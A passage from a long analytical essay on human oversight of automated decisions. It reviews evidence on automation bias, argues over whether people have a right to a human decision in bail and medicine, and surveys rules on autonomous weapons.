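Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The police may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a line-up based only on such a match, and they must train officers in the technology's risks. The line-up rule is the better part of the settlement because it does not depend on an officer noticing that a convincing match is wrong.

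### Experiments with people and AI

Researchers rarely know the right answer in field studies, but in experiments they can choose tasks where they do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but would matter over thousands of cases.

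People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person to a better AI tended to make the results worse. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed gains. As Wilson and colleagues note, better models may therefore lead to worse combined results. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, so a growing number of reviewers are probably checking systems that are better at the task than they are.

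Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two experiments on crime prediction. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the other, the advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm.

These experiments often give participants only the information the software has, so they are weaker evidence about judges who can question the person appearing before them.

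#### Doctors

Doctors have more training than most people in these experiments, and their errors can injure patients. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% correctly, and even the most experienced only 46%.

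*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found the opposite problem, that doctors got almost no benefit from a system that scored higher than they did. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it.

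The two trials suggest that telling reviewers to be more sceptical is poor advice, because the radiologists trusted the suggestions too much and the diagnosticians trusted them too little. Both groups lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women had much better results. Normally two radiologists read each scan. Here, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and did not raise significantly more false alarms. The trial shows that radiologists did better with the software than without it, but it did not test whether they also did better than the software alone. I think much of the improvement came from the division of work, which reserved second readings for the scans most likely to need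 them.

#### Biased systems

Lawmakers often want human oversight because they expect people to notice discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

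In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates, sometimes with AI recommendations that favoured certain racial groups. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With biased recommendations, they mostly adopted the bias, following it about 90% of the time when it was severe.

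Neither experiment put anyone's liberty at stake, and a judge may take more care than someone choosing between imaginary job candidates. But even a careful judge cannot tell from one man's file that the software gives higher scores to everyone in his district.

### Reviewers who caught errors

The best evidence that reviewers can correct software comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether the county should investigate. The fault made some scores wrong, and the staff did not know. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with the staff's decisions.

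The staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is close to what a reviewer should do, and these were experienced workers deciding about real families.

Unlike the security contractor in Detroit, they also had information of their own. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a score of 3 for a child with a long history of injuries would look odd.

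The study does not show that the staff caught every bad score, or that they were right whenever they departed from a good one. It also concerns a fault in the calculation, whereas a score that is always biased in the same way may never look odd to people who are used to it.

Still, staff in the same county seem to have reduced one kind of unfairness. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions were more accurate, but it contrasts with the Virginia courts that relied most on scores, where the racial gap widened.

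### Which conditions help

Of the conditions that may help reviewers correct the machine's errors, having their own source of information has the best support, though mostly from comparisons of different settings rather than from a trial that varied it. The child-welfare staff had such a source, as did the few bail judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues, but the people who checked the match with Robert Williams did not. This is an argument for having defendants attend their bail hearings and speak.

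Reviewers defer less to software when they have to decide before seeing its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first. People using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who were given the advice with an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional view first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a first view therefore makes reviewers more independent, which is valuable, but has not reliably made them more accurate.

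Feedback seems to help people predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they were told after each answer whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. A bail judge could get feedback on the people she releases but never on those she detains, so she would learn only of mistaken releases. I know of no trial of feedback for judges who review scores.

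Training has had more disappointing results. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong AI advice scored 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped, but the training was plainly not enough to stop wrong advice from lowering scores. A narrower exercise had better results at the University of Washington, where people who first took a test of their unconscious biases made choices that were 13% less biased.

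Giving reviewers more time has so far been recommended more than tested. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that American pretrial hearings last two to five minutes, which is probably too short to find a mistake in a file. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct answers for wrong AI advice more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that randomly gives some judges ten minutes and others forty, though it would cost little compared with court software.

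*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that overseers have rigorous training and enough authority to challenge a system's output, much like the AI Act. Reviewers need that authority to correct errors, but it did little good where nothing prompted them to use it. Spanish officers could change the VioGén rating, and the Detroit detective could have dropped the case.

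## Whether an accurate machine decision could still wrong the person

A system that hardly ever erred would not need reviewers to correct it. Suppose such a system, with a better record than any judge, orders the man in the case detained without a human taking part. Suppose also that he would have attacked someone if released, and that an ideal judge would have sent him to the same cell for the same length of time. If the order still wrongs him, it must be for some reason other than the result.

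An accurate decision could still wrong a person because of how it was reached. A court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without letting him speak, and a surgeon wrongs a patient by removing her diseased appendix against her will, even if the operation saves her life. The dispute is about whether deciding without a human is a wrong of the same kind. If it is, the officials who left the decision to the software would have committed it, because software has no duties to anyone.

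### Respect for the person detained

The American law professor Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people have no general right to a human decision. Huq considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part, the quality of the state's reasoning or the wider effects on society could justify such a right, and finds none of them sufficient.

On dignity, Huq replies that human decisions are often degrading. In a crowded court, a powerful stranger goes over the defendant's failings in public, ranks him within minutes and may dislike him. An impersonal machine could spare him some of this. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

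The point about how it feels to face a judge is fair, but an act can wrong people who feel fine about it or never find out, as when a doctor reads a patient's file out of curiosity.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. The argument concerns people whose role already gives them duties to someone, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. They owe that person "recognition respect", which here means that somebody who appreciates what is at stake for that person's life must make the decision and communicate it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. When a system orders two months in jail, nobody has borne that weight, even if every expert would have agreed with the order.

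This explains why a detention order issued by a machine might insult someone when a traffic light does not, but the same objection applies to many human decisions. A judge who has four minutes and a risk score bears very little of the weight of the decision. A human can also decide carefully and still treat people as things. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let a minister order a hijacked plane shot down, because the law treated the people on board as objects.

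So a human decision does not guarantee respect. Susienka's claim that respect requires a human decision is more plausible where a human would really attend to the man. But if judges err more often than the system, some of the resulting harm falls on the people whom released defendants attack.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a different reason for human judges. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that a juror can recognize that she might have been the defendant. They would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this shared vulnerability encourages mercy, which they think is impossible to automate even in principle.

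Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters only for the ends it serves, and that courts with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. Existing courts also sometimes lack role reversal. For example, a judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's detention for deportation, although she could never face deportation herself.

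Human discretion can be part of the problem. Sparks and Jayaram connect automated law enforcement with non-domination, the ideal that nobody should live at the mercy of another person's will. A defendant whose detention may depend on how well the judge slept is, in a small way, at her mercy. Software would not completely remove this dependence, since somebody chooses the score at which it detains people, but that person would have to choose one score for everyone and could publish it.

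### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Besides producing accurate percentages, the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards and must respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details to later work. The right would apply where the state makes decisions in large numbers and has enough past data to make predictions, which includes bail but not most trials.

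Huq prefers this right because improving a system helps everyone it affects, whereas a human who reviews single cases may add errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had previously bound them. Differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that what matters is whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred about her, since criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions. If people like her could appeal to a human, people with false stories would appeal too, and the wealthy and well-informed would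 probably appeal most.

The comparison with trials seems to work against Huq. Criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people, but no decent court would dismiss a prisoner's solid new alibi because its overall error rate is acceptable. Anyone who can show that the state is holding them by mistake has a claim to release, however good the system is. They need somewhere to take that claim, although this does not prove that only a human could consider it.

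Huq's argument may not cover the man's case, because it excludes decisions with an ethical component, which Huq did not expect machines to make well in the foreseeable future. Whether detention is proportionate, which a European judge has to decide, is partly an ethical question. The exclusion looks harder to justify now that language models apply legal tests so well.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, endorses Huq's argument and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the flaws in human decisions don't make machine decisions better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that this right has failed on both accuracy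 and dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

### Who answers for the decision

We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we cannot do this with machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict how the machines will behave. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the results.

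In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to military robots. They might act independently enough for commanders to deny responsibility, but nobody could meaningfully blame a robot. Sparrow thought someone must be answerable for deaths in war, so he opposed using the robots.

Critics of the argument reply that many people can answer for such a system. Those people cannot predict each output, but they know the system will sometimes err and choose to use it anyway. The owner of a dangerous dog is likewise responsible for an unexpected bite. In the man's case, the company would answer for how it tested the software, the court's managers would answer for buying it, and whoever set the threshold would answer for how many people it detains. A senior official could also accept responsibility in advance for everything the software does.

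This reply to Matthias and Sparrow is convincing, at least for software that a court has chosen and had time to test. If the system is right about the man, there is also no mistake for anyone to answer for.

But all these people answer for a policy. An official can show the man the error rates to explain why the court uses the software, but if he asks why he is in jail, she can only say that the software put him there. A judge who had considered his case could tell him why she thought he should be there, and he could argue with her. An official could do the same if she read his file afterwards and either adopted the decision as her own or released him. The remaining part of the responsibility argument therefore requires somebody to answer for holding him, but it doesn't require a person to make the first decision.

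Sentencing may be different. Some philosophers of punishment think that a sentence condemns the offender on the community's behalf, which software cannot do. That would be a good reason for human judges to pass sentence, but it does not apply to the man's case, because no court has convicted him and a bail decision should not condemn him.

### A hearing and reasons from a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who says that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. A language model could now ask the man where he was, check his story against a clinic's records and change its output. If a hearing matters because it can affect the result, this exchange would count as one.

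An opinion article in The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges compute and do not deliberate, and so cannot make people feel that anyone has listened to them. The objection holds only if it matters that another person takes in what a defendant says, even when it does not change the decision. It might matter, because a judge who hears 50 similar stories can come to think the law itself is unjust and say so publicly. But this benefits later defendants more than the defendant in the current case.

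Fluent reasons are now easy to produce. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time it takes to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool drafts the ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee signs or revises it. If the referee disagrees with the draft, the state agency investigates the discrepancy. The claimant would get a full set of reasons signed by a human, but the referee could hardly have thought them through in five minutes.

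The reasons given may also be misleading. A language model's explanation might cite the man's criminal record when his address had changed the outcome. Judges' explanations can be unreliable too. Some bail judges detained more low-risk people just after hearing about another defendant's violence, and presumably none of them gave that as a reason.

Courts can test a system's reasons more easily than a judge's. They can run the man's file again with a different address, and if the order changes although the reasons never mentioned the address, they were incomplete at best. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's similar point that nobody can reliably check a human judge for bias by presenting a case again with only the defendant's race changed. A system that listened, explained its decisions and passed many such tests would satisfy most of the argument for a hearing and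 reasons, but not the objection that the listener has to be a person.

### A coin, a copying judge and an appeal

These arguments are easier to separate if we compare the accurate system with three other ways of deciding whether to detain the man.

| | Accurate system alone | Coin toss | Judge who copies the score | Accurate system, then full appeal to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do facts about him affect the result? | Yes | No | Only through the score | Yes |
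| Does a human consider his case? | No | No | No | Yes, on appeal |
| Who can answer for holding him? | Officials, for using the system | Officials, for using a coin | The judge, for copying | The appeal judge, for her decision |

Deciding cases by coin flip gives every defendant the same chance and, over many cases, treats every group alike. It still wrongs each defendant, because nothing about them affects the result. An accurate system does not wrong defendants in this way.

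Huq illustrates the difference with a screensaver that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. The man's present score is like the owner's belief, since he would have the same score if he were one of the 70 people in 100 whom police would not rearrest. Huq thinks this difference matters for deterrence and perhaps for blame, but not for predictions such as those in bail hearings. In any case, a system could be right about nearly all of those 100 people only if it could tell the 30 from the 70, so the objection gets weaker as the system gets better.

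The judge who copies the score satisfies any rule that requires only a human decision. But she considers the man no more than the software does, so anyone who thinks the software's order wrongs him should think hers does too. Her order may be worse, because she neglected a duty to consider him. The arguments from respect and from a hearing therefore require a human to consider the man, which she does not do by merely signing the order. Only the responsibility argument favours her over the software, because the man can at least blame her.

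Now suppose that the system detains him on Friday, and on Monday a judge hears him, reconsiders the whole case and can release him. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. If the hearing is automatic, it also avoids Huq's worry that the wealthy would appeal most. The judge listens to the man and can tell him why he is in jail. On Susienka's argument, detaining him over the weekend might still wrong him, but much less than detaining him for two months without any human considering his case.

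Appeals have a drawback if the system really is more accurate than the judges who hear them. Suppose 5 of every 100 people it detains would have done no harm, and judges release 3 of those 5 but also 6 of the other 95. The appeals would free 3 people whom the state had no good reason to hold, and lead to 6 offences. Supporters of appeals should admit this instead of claiming that a hearing always improves the result. A court could reduce the number of offences by allowing judges to reverse an order only if they state what the system missed.

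On balance, the man has a good complaint against the officials if they keep him in jail for weeks without anyone considering his case, even though the system was right about him. His complaint about the first night is much weaker.

### Whether people see machine decisions as less fair

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with American participants. In the first, each participant read one of three stories, in which a man called John Smith failed to get a refund for a camera, was denied bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. The second experiment used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

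| Change in the story | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithm was not measurably larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. A hearing also improved perceived fairness about as much before an algorithm as before a human. In the bail experiment, participants thought an algorithm that held a hearing and reached a decision people could follow was about as fair as a judge who did neither, but less fair than a judge who did both.

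The stories described both the judges and the algorithms as highly accurate, but participants apparently did not believe this equally of both. Chen and colleagues estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the gap in the bail experiment and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John explains 12%, and whether he had a voice only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, people object to machine judges largely because they expect the machines to make mistakes or overlook things, and that objection would not apply to a system that did neither.

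Other studies also find distrust. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use risk scores for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. It also describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than members of the majority did, perhaps because they had had worse experiences with human judges.

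Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study, thought that humans brought emotional capacity and respect to decisions. They also saw an advantage in human inconsistency, because someone turned down by one official can try another. Better explanations may not remove distrust of machine decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments for *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* and concluded that there may be no best way to explain an algorithm's decision.

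Courts have reason to care about these attitudes. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. Attitudes can also change the law. Shany lists broad political support among the things that have helped justify new human rights.

But attitudes cannot show whether the man was wronged. The participants were judging a stranger's case, and none of them faced jail. Detaining him by coin toss would wrong him even if most people approved of it. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children. That may well be true, but people can also get used to treatment they should have resisted.

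## Which decisions about the body need a human

Officials impose arrest and detention on people who usually object, and the officials nearly always have some time to think first. Many machines that affect the body operate under different conditions. A literal rule that a human must decide whenever a system's output could affect someone's physical integrity would forbid some of the most useful of these machines.

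An automated external defibrillator reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determines whether an electric shock might restore a normal one. Most models require a bystander to press a button, but fully automatic ones give a warning and then deliver the shock. A closed-loop insulin pump reads its wearer's blood sugar about every five minutes and adjusts the insulin, so it can make 288 adjustments a day, many of them while the wearer sleeps. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a driver who took a second to approve emergency braking might already have hit a pedestrian. EU law has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024.

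These devices can also injure people. Too much insulin can kill, and a car that brakes for a shadow may cause the driver behind to crash into it. So their makers can't avoid the rule by claiming that the devices don't affect physical integrity.

Some lawmakers have recognised that injury alone is too broad a test. Delfino's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Fundamental Rights* quotes a 2020 European Parliament proposal that classed technology as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of injury or harm "in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules". A well-made defibrillator breaches neither, but that wording doesn't explain why an automatic shock from a defibrillator is acceptable and one from a police robot might not be.

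### Harm, protection and consent

An automatic action that affects someone's body is much easier to justify when it protects that person, as a defibrillator's shock does, than when it is meant to stop them, as a shock from a robot's stun gun is.

However, people who use force often describe it as protection. Suppose a psychiatric ward installs a system that detects agitation and releases a sedative into a detained patient's drip. The hospital may sincerely believe that this keeps him from hurting himself. But if he has refused the drug, he has as much reason to want a human to consider his refusal as the man in the bail case has to want a judge. Someone with an insulin pump also receives a drug automatically, but she chose the pump and can take it off.

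Consent can't explain every case, because a person in cardiac arrest can't give it. In an emergency, rescuers may normally treat unconscious people on the assumption that they would want to live. But if a woman has validly refused resuscitation, an automatic shock wrongs her even if it saves her life. The defibrillator has no way to detect her refusal, and a bystander who has never met her probably wouldn't know about it either. Requiring the bystander's approval would therefore protect very few people's wishes, and the delay could kill others. Someone with an implanted defibrillator can protect her wishes by asking her doctors to switch off the shocks when she is dying.

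The requirement for a human should also extend to decisions where no machine acts on the body, because people can be harmed when an institution withholds protection they want. If Spain's VioGén system wrongly rates a woman as low risk, she may get too little police protection. An insurer's refusal to pay for an operation can do similar damage.

### The cost of waiting

Without treatment, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7% to 10% a minute. Waiting two minutes for a doctor to approve treatment would probably lose more lives than the doctor's judgment saved. If a bail judge takes an extra hour over a file, the defendant spends another hour in custody, which matters but is reasonable when the decision could keep him there for two months.

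Institutions can create the time pressure themselves, though. A police officer facing a man with a knife may have only a second to save her own life. A robot in the same position has no life to save, so it can usually back away while a human decides. Only danger to someone else, such as a hostage, would justify a rushed decision.

When deciding whether a human should approve an action, comparing the harm of acting unnecessarily with the harm of failing to act is more useful than asking whether the decision is irreversible. UNESCO wants humans to make the final determination on irreversible decisions, but nobody can undo a defibrillator's shock, or the death that may follow from withholding it. An unnecessary shock is dangerous, but failing to give a necessary one is usually fatal. An insulin pump can often correct a slightly wrong dose at its next reading. An unnecessary amputation lasts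 for life, and most patients who need one can safely wait while a surgeon checks. The case for human approval is therefore far stronger for amputations than for defibrillators, although both have permanent effects.

### Choosing a rule and applying it

People make decisions about automatic devices before the devices act. A doctor and patient set an insulin pump's target for blood sugar, and engineers choose how close a pedestrian must be before a car brakes automatically. The device then applies these settings to whatever its sensors detect.

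This works well when the sensors can measure nearly everything that matters. A glucose reading gives the pump most of the information it needs, although the pump may be unable to detect that its wearer is about to go running. Bail is different, because no rule chosen in advance can cover every fact that may matter, such as the man's visit to a clinic with his mother.

These distinctions support requiring human review for fewer decisions than the term "physical integrity" suggests. A human should consider the individual case before an institution harms or confines someone against their will, or refuses them care they need, unless waiting would do serious damage. For a device that protects people who want its protection, it is enough that humans carefully choose the rule it follows, test it and can switch it off.

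### Who decides in medicine

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) puts "protecting human autonomy" first among its six principles. The principle covers both meanings of "human autonomy", since humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and patients should give valid informed consent. An automated insulin pump reduces clinicians' control while increasing the patient's. It is compatible with the principle only if choosing the pump and its limits counts as staying in control, which seems the sensible reading.

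Italy's Law 132/2025 is more specific. AI may support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always remains with a doctor. Patients have a right to know that AI is involved, and health services may not use AI to apply discriminatory criteria in choosing who gets care. The law also requires periodic checks of the systems to minimise errors.

Since January 2025, California has required that when an insurer refuses, delays or changes care on the ground that it is not medically necessary, a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software used in the assessment may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients.

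The California law does not stop software from approving treatment. Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may leave the patient in pain or worse. Insurers also save money by refusing treatment, which gives them a reason to want software that refuses often. The argument for automating releases from jail but not detentions is similar, though a person wrongly released can injure someone else, a risk that an unnecessary scan does not carry.

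A doctor's signature may do little to protect patients. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with an algorithm's help, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, those doctors could not have considered the patients' individual circumstances, a step California now requires.

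#### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has gone the other way. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight loosens in stages:

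- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician starts as a gate, checking decisions before they take effect, and becomes an auditor, checking them afterwards. By the 101st patient, a physician who spots a mistake may therefore have to tell the patient to stop using a cream they already have.

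Italy's law would apparently forbid the later stages, since a doctor would no longer make the decision. Utah's approach seems better for this use, because the patient has asked for treatment and can stop applying the cream, and a skin reaction usually heals. There is plenty of time for a doctor to look at each case, but that alone doesn't make a human decision worthwhile, and patients might wait weeks for an appointment.

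The schedule may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be reckless for a dangerous drug such as a blood thinner. If the system made one serious mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would be about a 61% chance that none occurred among the first 500 patients, so a clean record at that point would be weak evidence of safety. A weekly sample could easily miss the mistakes too.

Utah lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Some of these drugs are riskier than acne cream, but a clinician has already chosen the drug for each patient. The system still has to detect changes, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine that reacts badly with the old one.

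#### Where informed consent fits

When a competent patient is free to refuse treatment, her decision matters most. A doctor may not give her a treatment she has declined, even if the doctor approves of it. Medical expertise is still needed when she consents, because few patients can judge whether a drug will damage their kidneys. This is partly why the law normally requires a doctor's prescription.

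A doctor contributes knowledge, and it is possible in principle to show that a machine has enough of it. In some trials, doctors followed a machine's wrong suggestions or gained little from its good ones, so a doctor's approval may not always make treatment safer. However accurate a machine is, it can't replace the patient's consent, because she has the right to refuse treatment even if refusing is a mistake.

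To give informed consent to an AI prescription, a patient should know that no doctor has looked at her case, how often the system makes mistakes and how to reach a human. Patients in Italy have a right to know that AI is involved, but that covers only part of this. An acne patient who read "AI-assisted care" on a form would not know whether a physician had approved the cream or might check it next week.

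Surgery complicates consent because a patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw it. Most surgical robots only carry out the surgeon's movements. If a robot made cuts by itself and found an unexpected growth, someone would have to consider whether the patient would want it removed now or would rather discuss it first. That person also needs to be able to stop the robot. Delfino observed in 2023 that there was still little guidance on liability for robot-assisted surgery, or on how much independence the surgeon should keep.

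### Human control over weapons

Almost every reason for having a human decide applies to lethal force, since the target has not consented and nobody can reverse a death. But soldiers also choose rules in advance, and states disagree about how close to the killing the human decision has to be.

The GGE on LAWS is an expert group that meets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator set the kind of target beforehand, as a doctor sets a pump's limits.

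US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

Even American supporters of the directive describe it differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* calls the standard flexible but reads it as requiring commanders to remain able to understand a system, intervene and override it. An article in War on the Rocks places the judgment earlier, in the decision to authorise force before deployment, and points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. On that reading, a commander could lose contact with a weapon after launch and still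 have exercised enough judgment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It sounds stricter than "judgment", which can end at launch, because control suggests that a human can still affect what happens afterwards. The phrase has no agreed definition either, and not all of its supporters want a human to approve every strike.

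#### Twenty drones in a valley

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones into a valley for six hours to destroy any tanks they find, and the enemy then jams all contact with them. Under the US directive, this could be acceptable if she understood how the drones worked, the military had tested them realistically and she had good reason to expect only tanks there.

The Red Cross might also accept it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A tank is unlikely to become a civilian object in six hours, whereas a bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning and full of civilians by the afternoon. The drones would still have to meet the other requirements for human control, and their users would have to be able to anticipate and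 limit the effects.

The European Parliament seems to take a stricter position on tanks than the Red Cross. *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, its press release on a January 2021 resolution, reports the demand that a human always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. Read literally, this would forbid the drones from choosing among the tanks. The resolution, which passed by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions, also calls for humans to make final court decisions and for people to be able to appeal decisions based on AI. Gilles Lebreton, who drafted it, wanted AI to remain a tool that assists decisions or helps people act.

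Suppose the commander sends the drones after armed men. The Red Cross would prohibit this, however good her judgment. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A soldier may drop his rifle after the commander has chosen the rule, and the law protects him from that moment, so here too a decision made in advance can miss the most important fact.

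The Red Cross also expects autonomous weapons that target people to spread to policing. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, when it is absolutely necessary in the circumstances. A rule written in advance could hardly establish that, which is a good reason to keep the police from using these weapons even if armies eventually do.

Supporters of autonomous military systems reply that requiring human control also puts soldiers at physical risk. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes an American operation in April 2026 that used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two-person crew of a plane shot down over Iran. Remotely operated drones could keep crews out of danger, but most become useless when an enemy cuts the communications link. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

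This is a strong argument for autonomous weapons that attack missiles or warships. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a missile can't surrender. The argument is weaker for weapons that target people, because jamming also prevents a human who might have noticed a surrender from calling off the attack.

### The UN talks

The expert group finished three years of work in Geneva on 5 September 2026. Its report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on weakening the text, and the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

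Those omissions matter because they concern what would make human control effective. The 2025 draft had listed practical measures, including limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and a ban on significant changes to the mission without human intervention. Such limits give a commander some control over a drone even when she can't see it, but much less if she can't predict what it will do within them.

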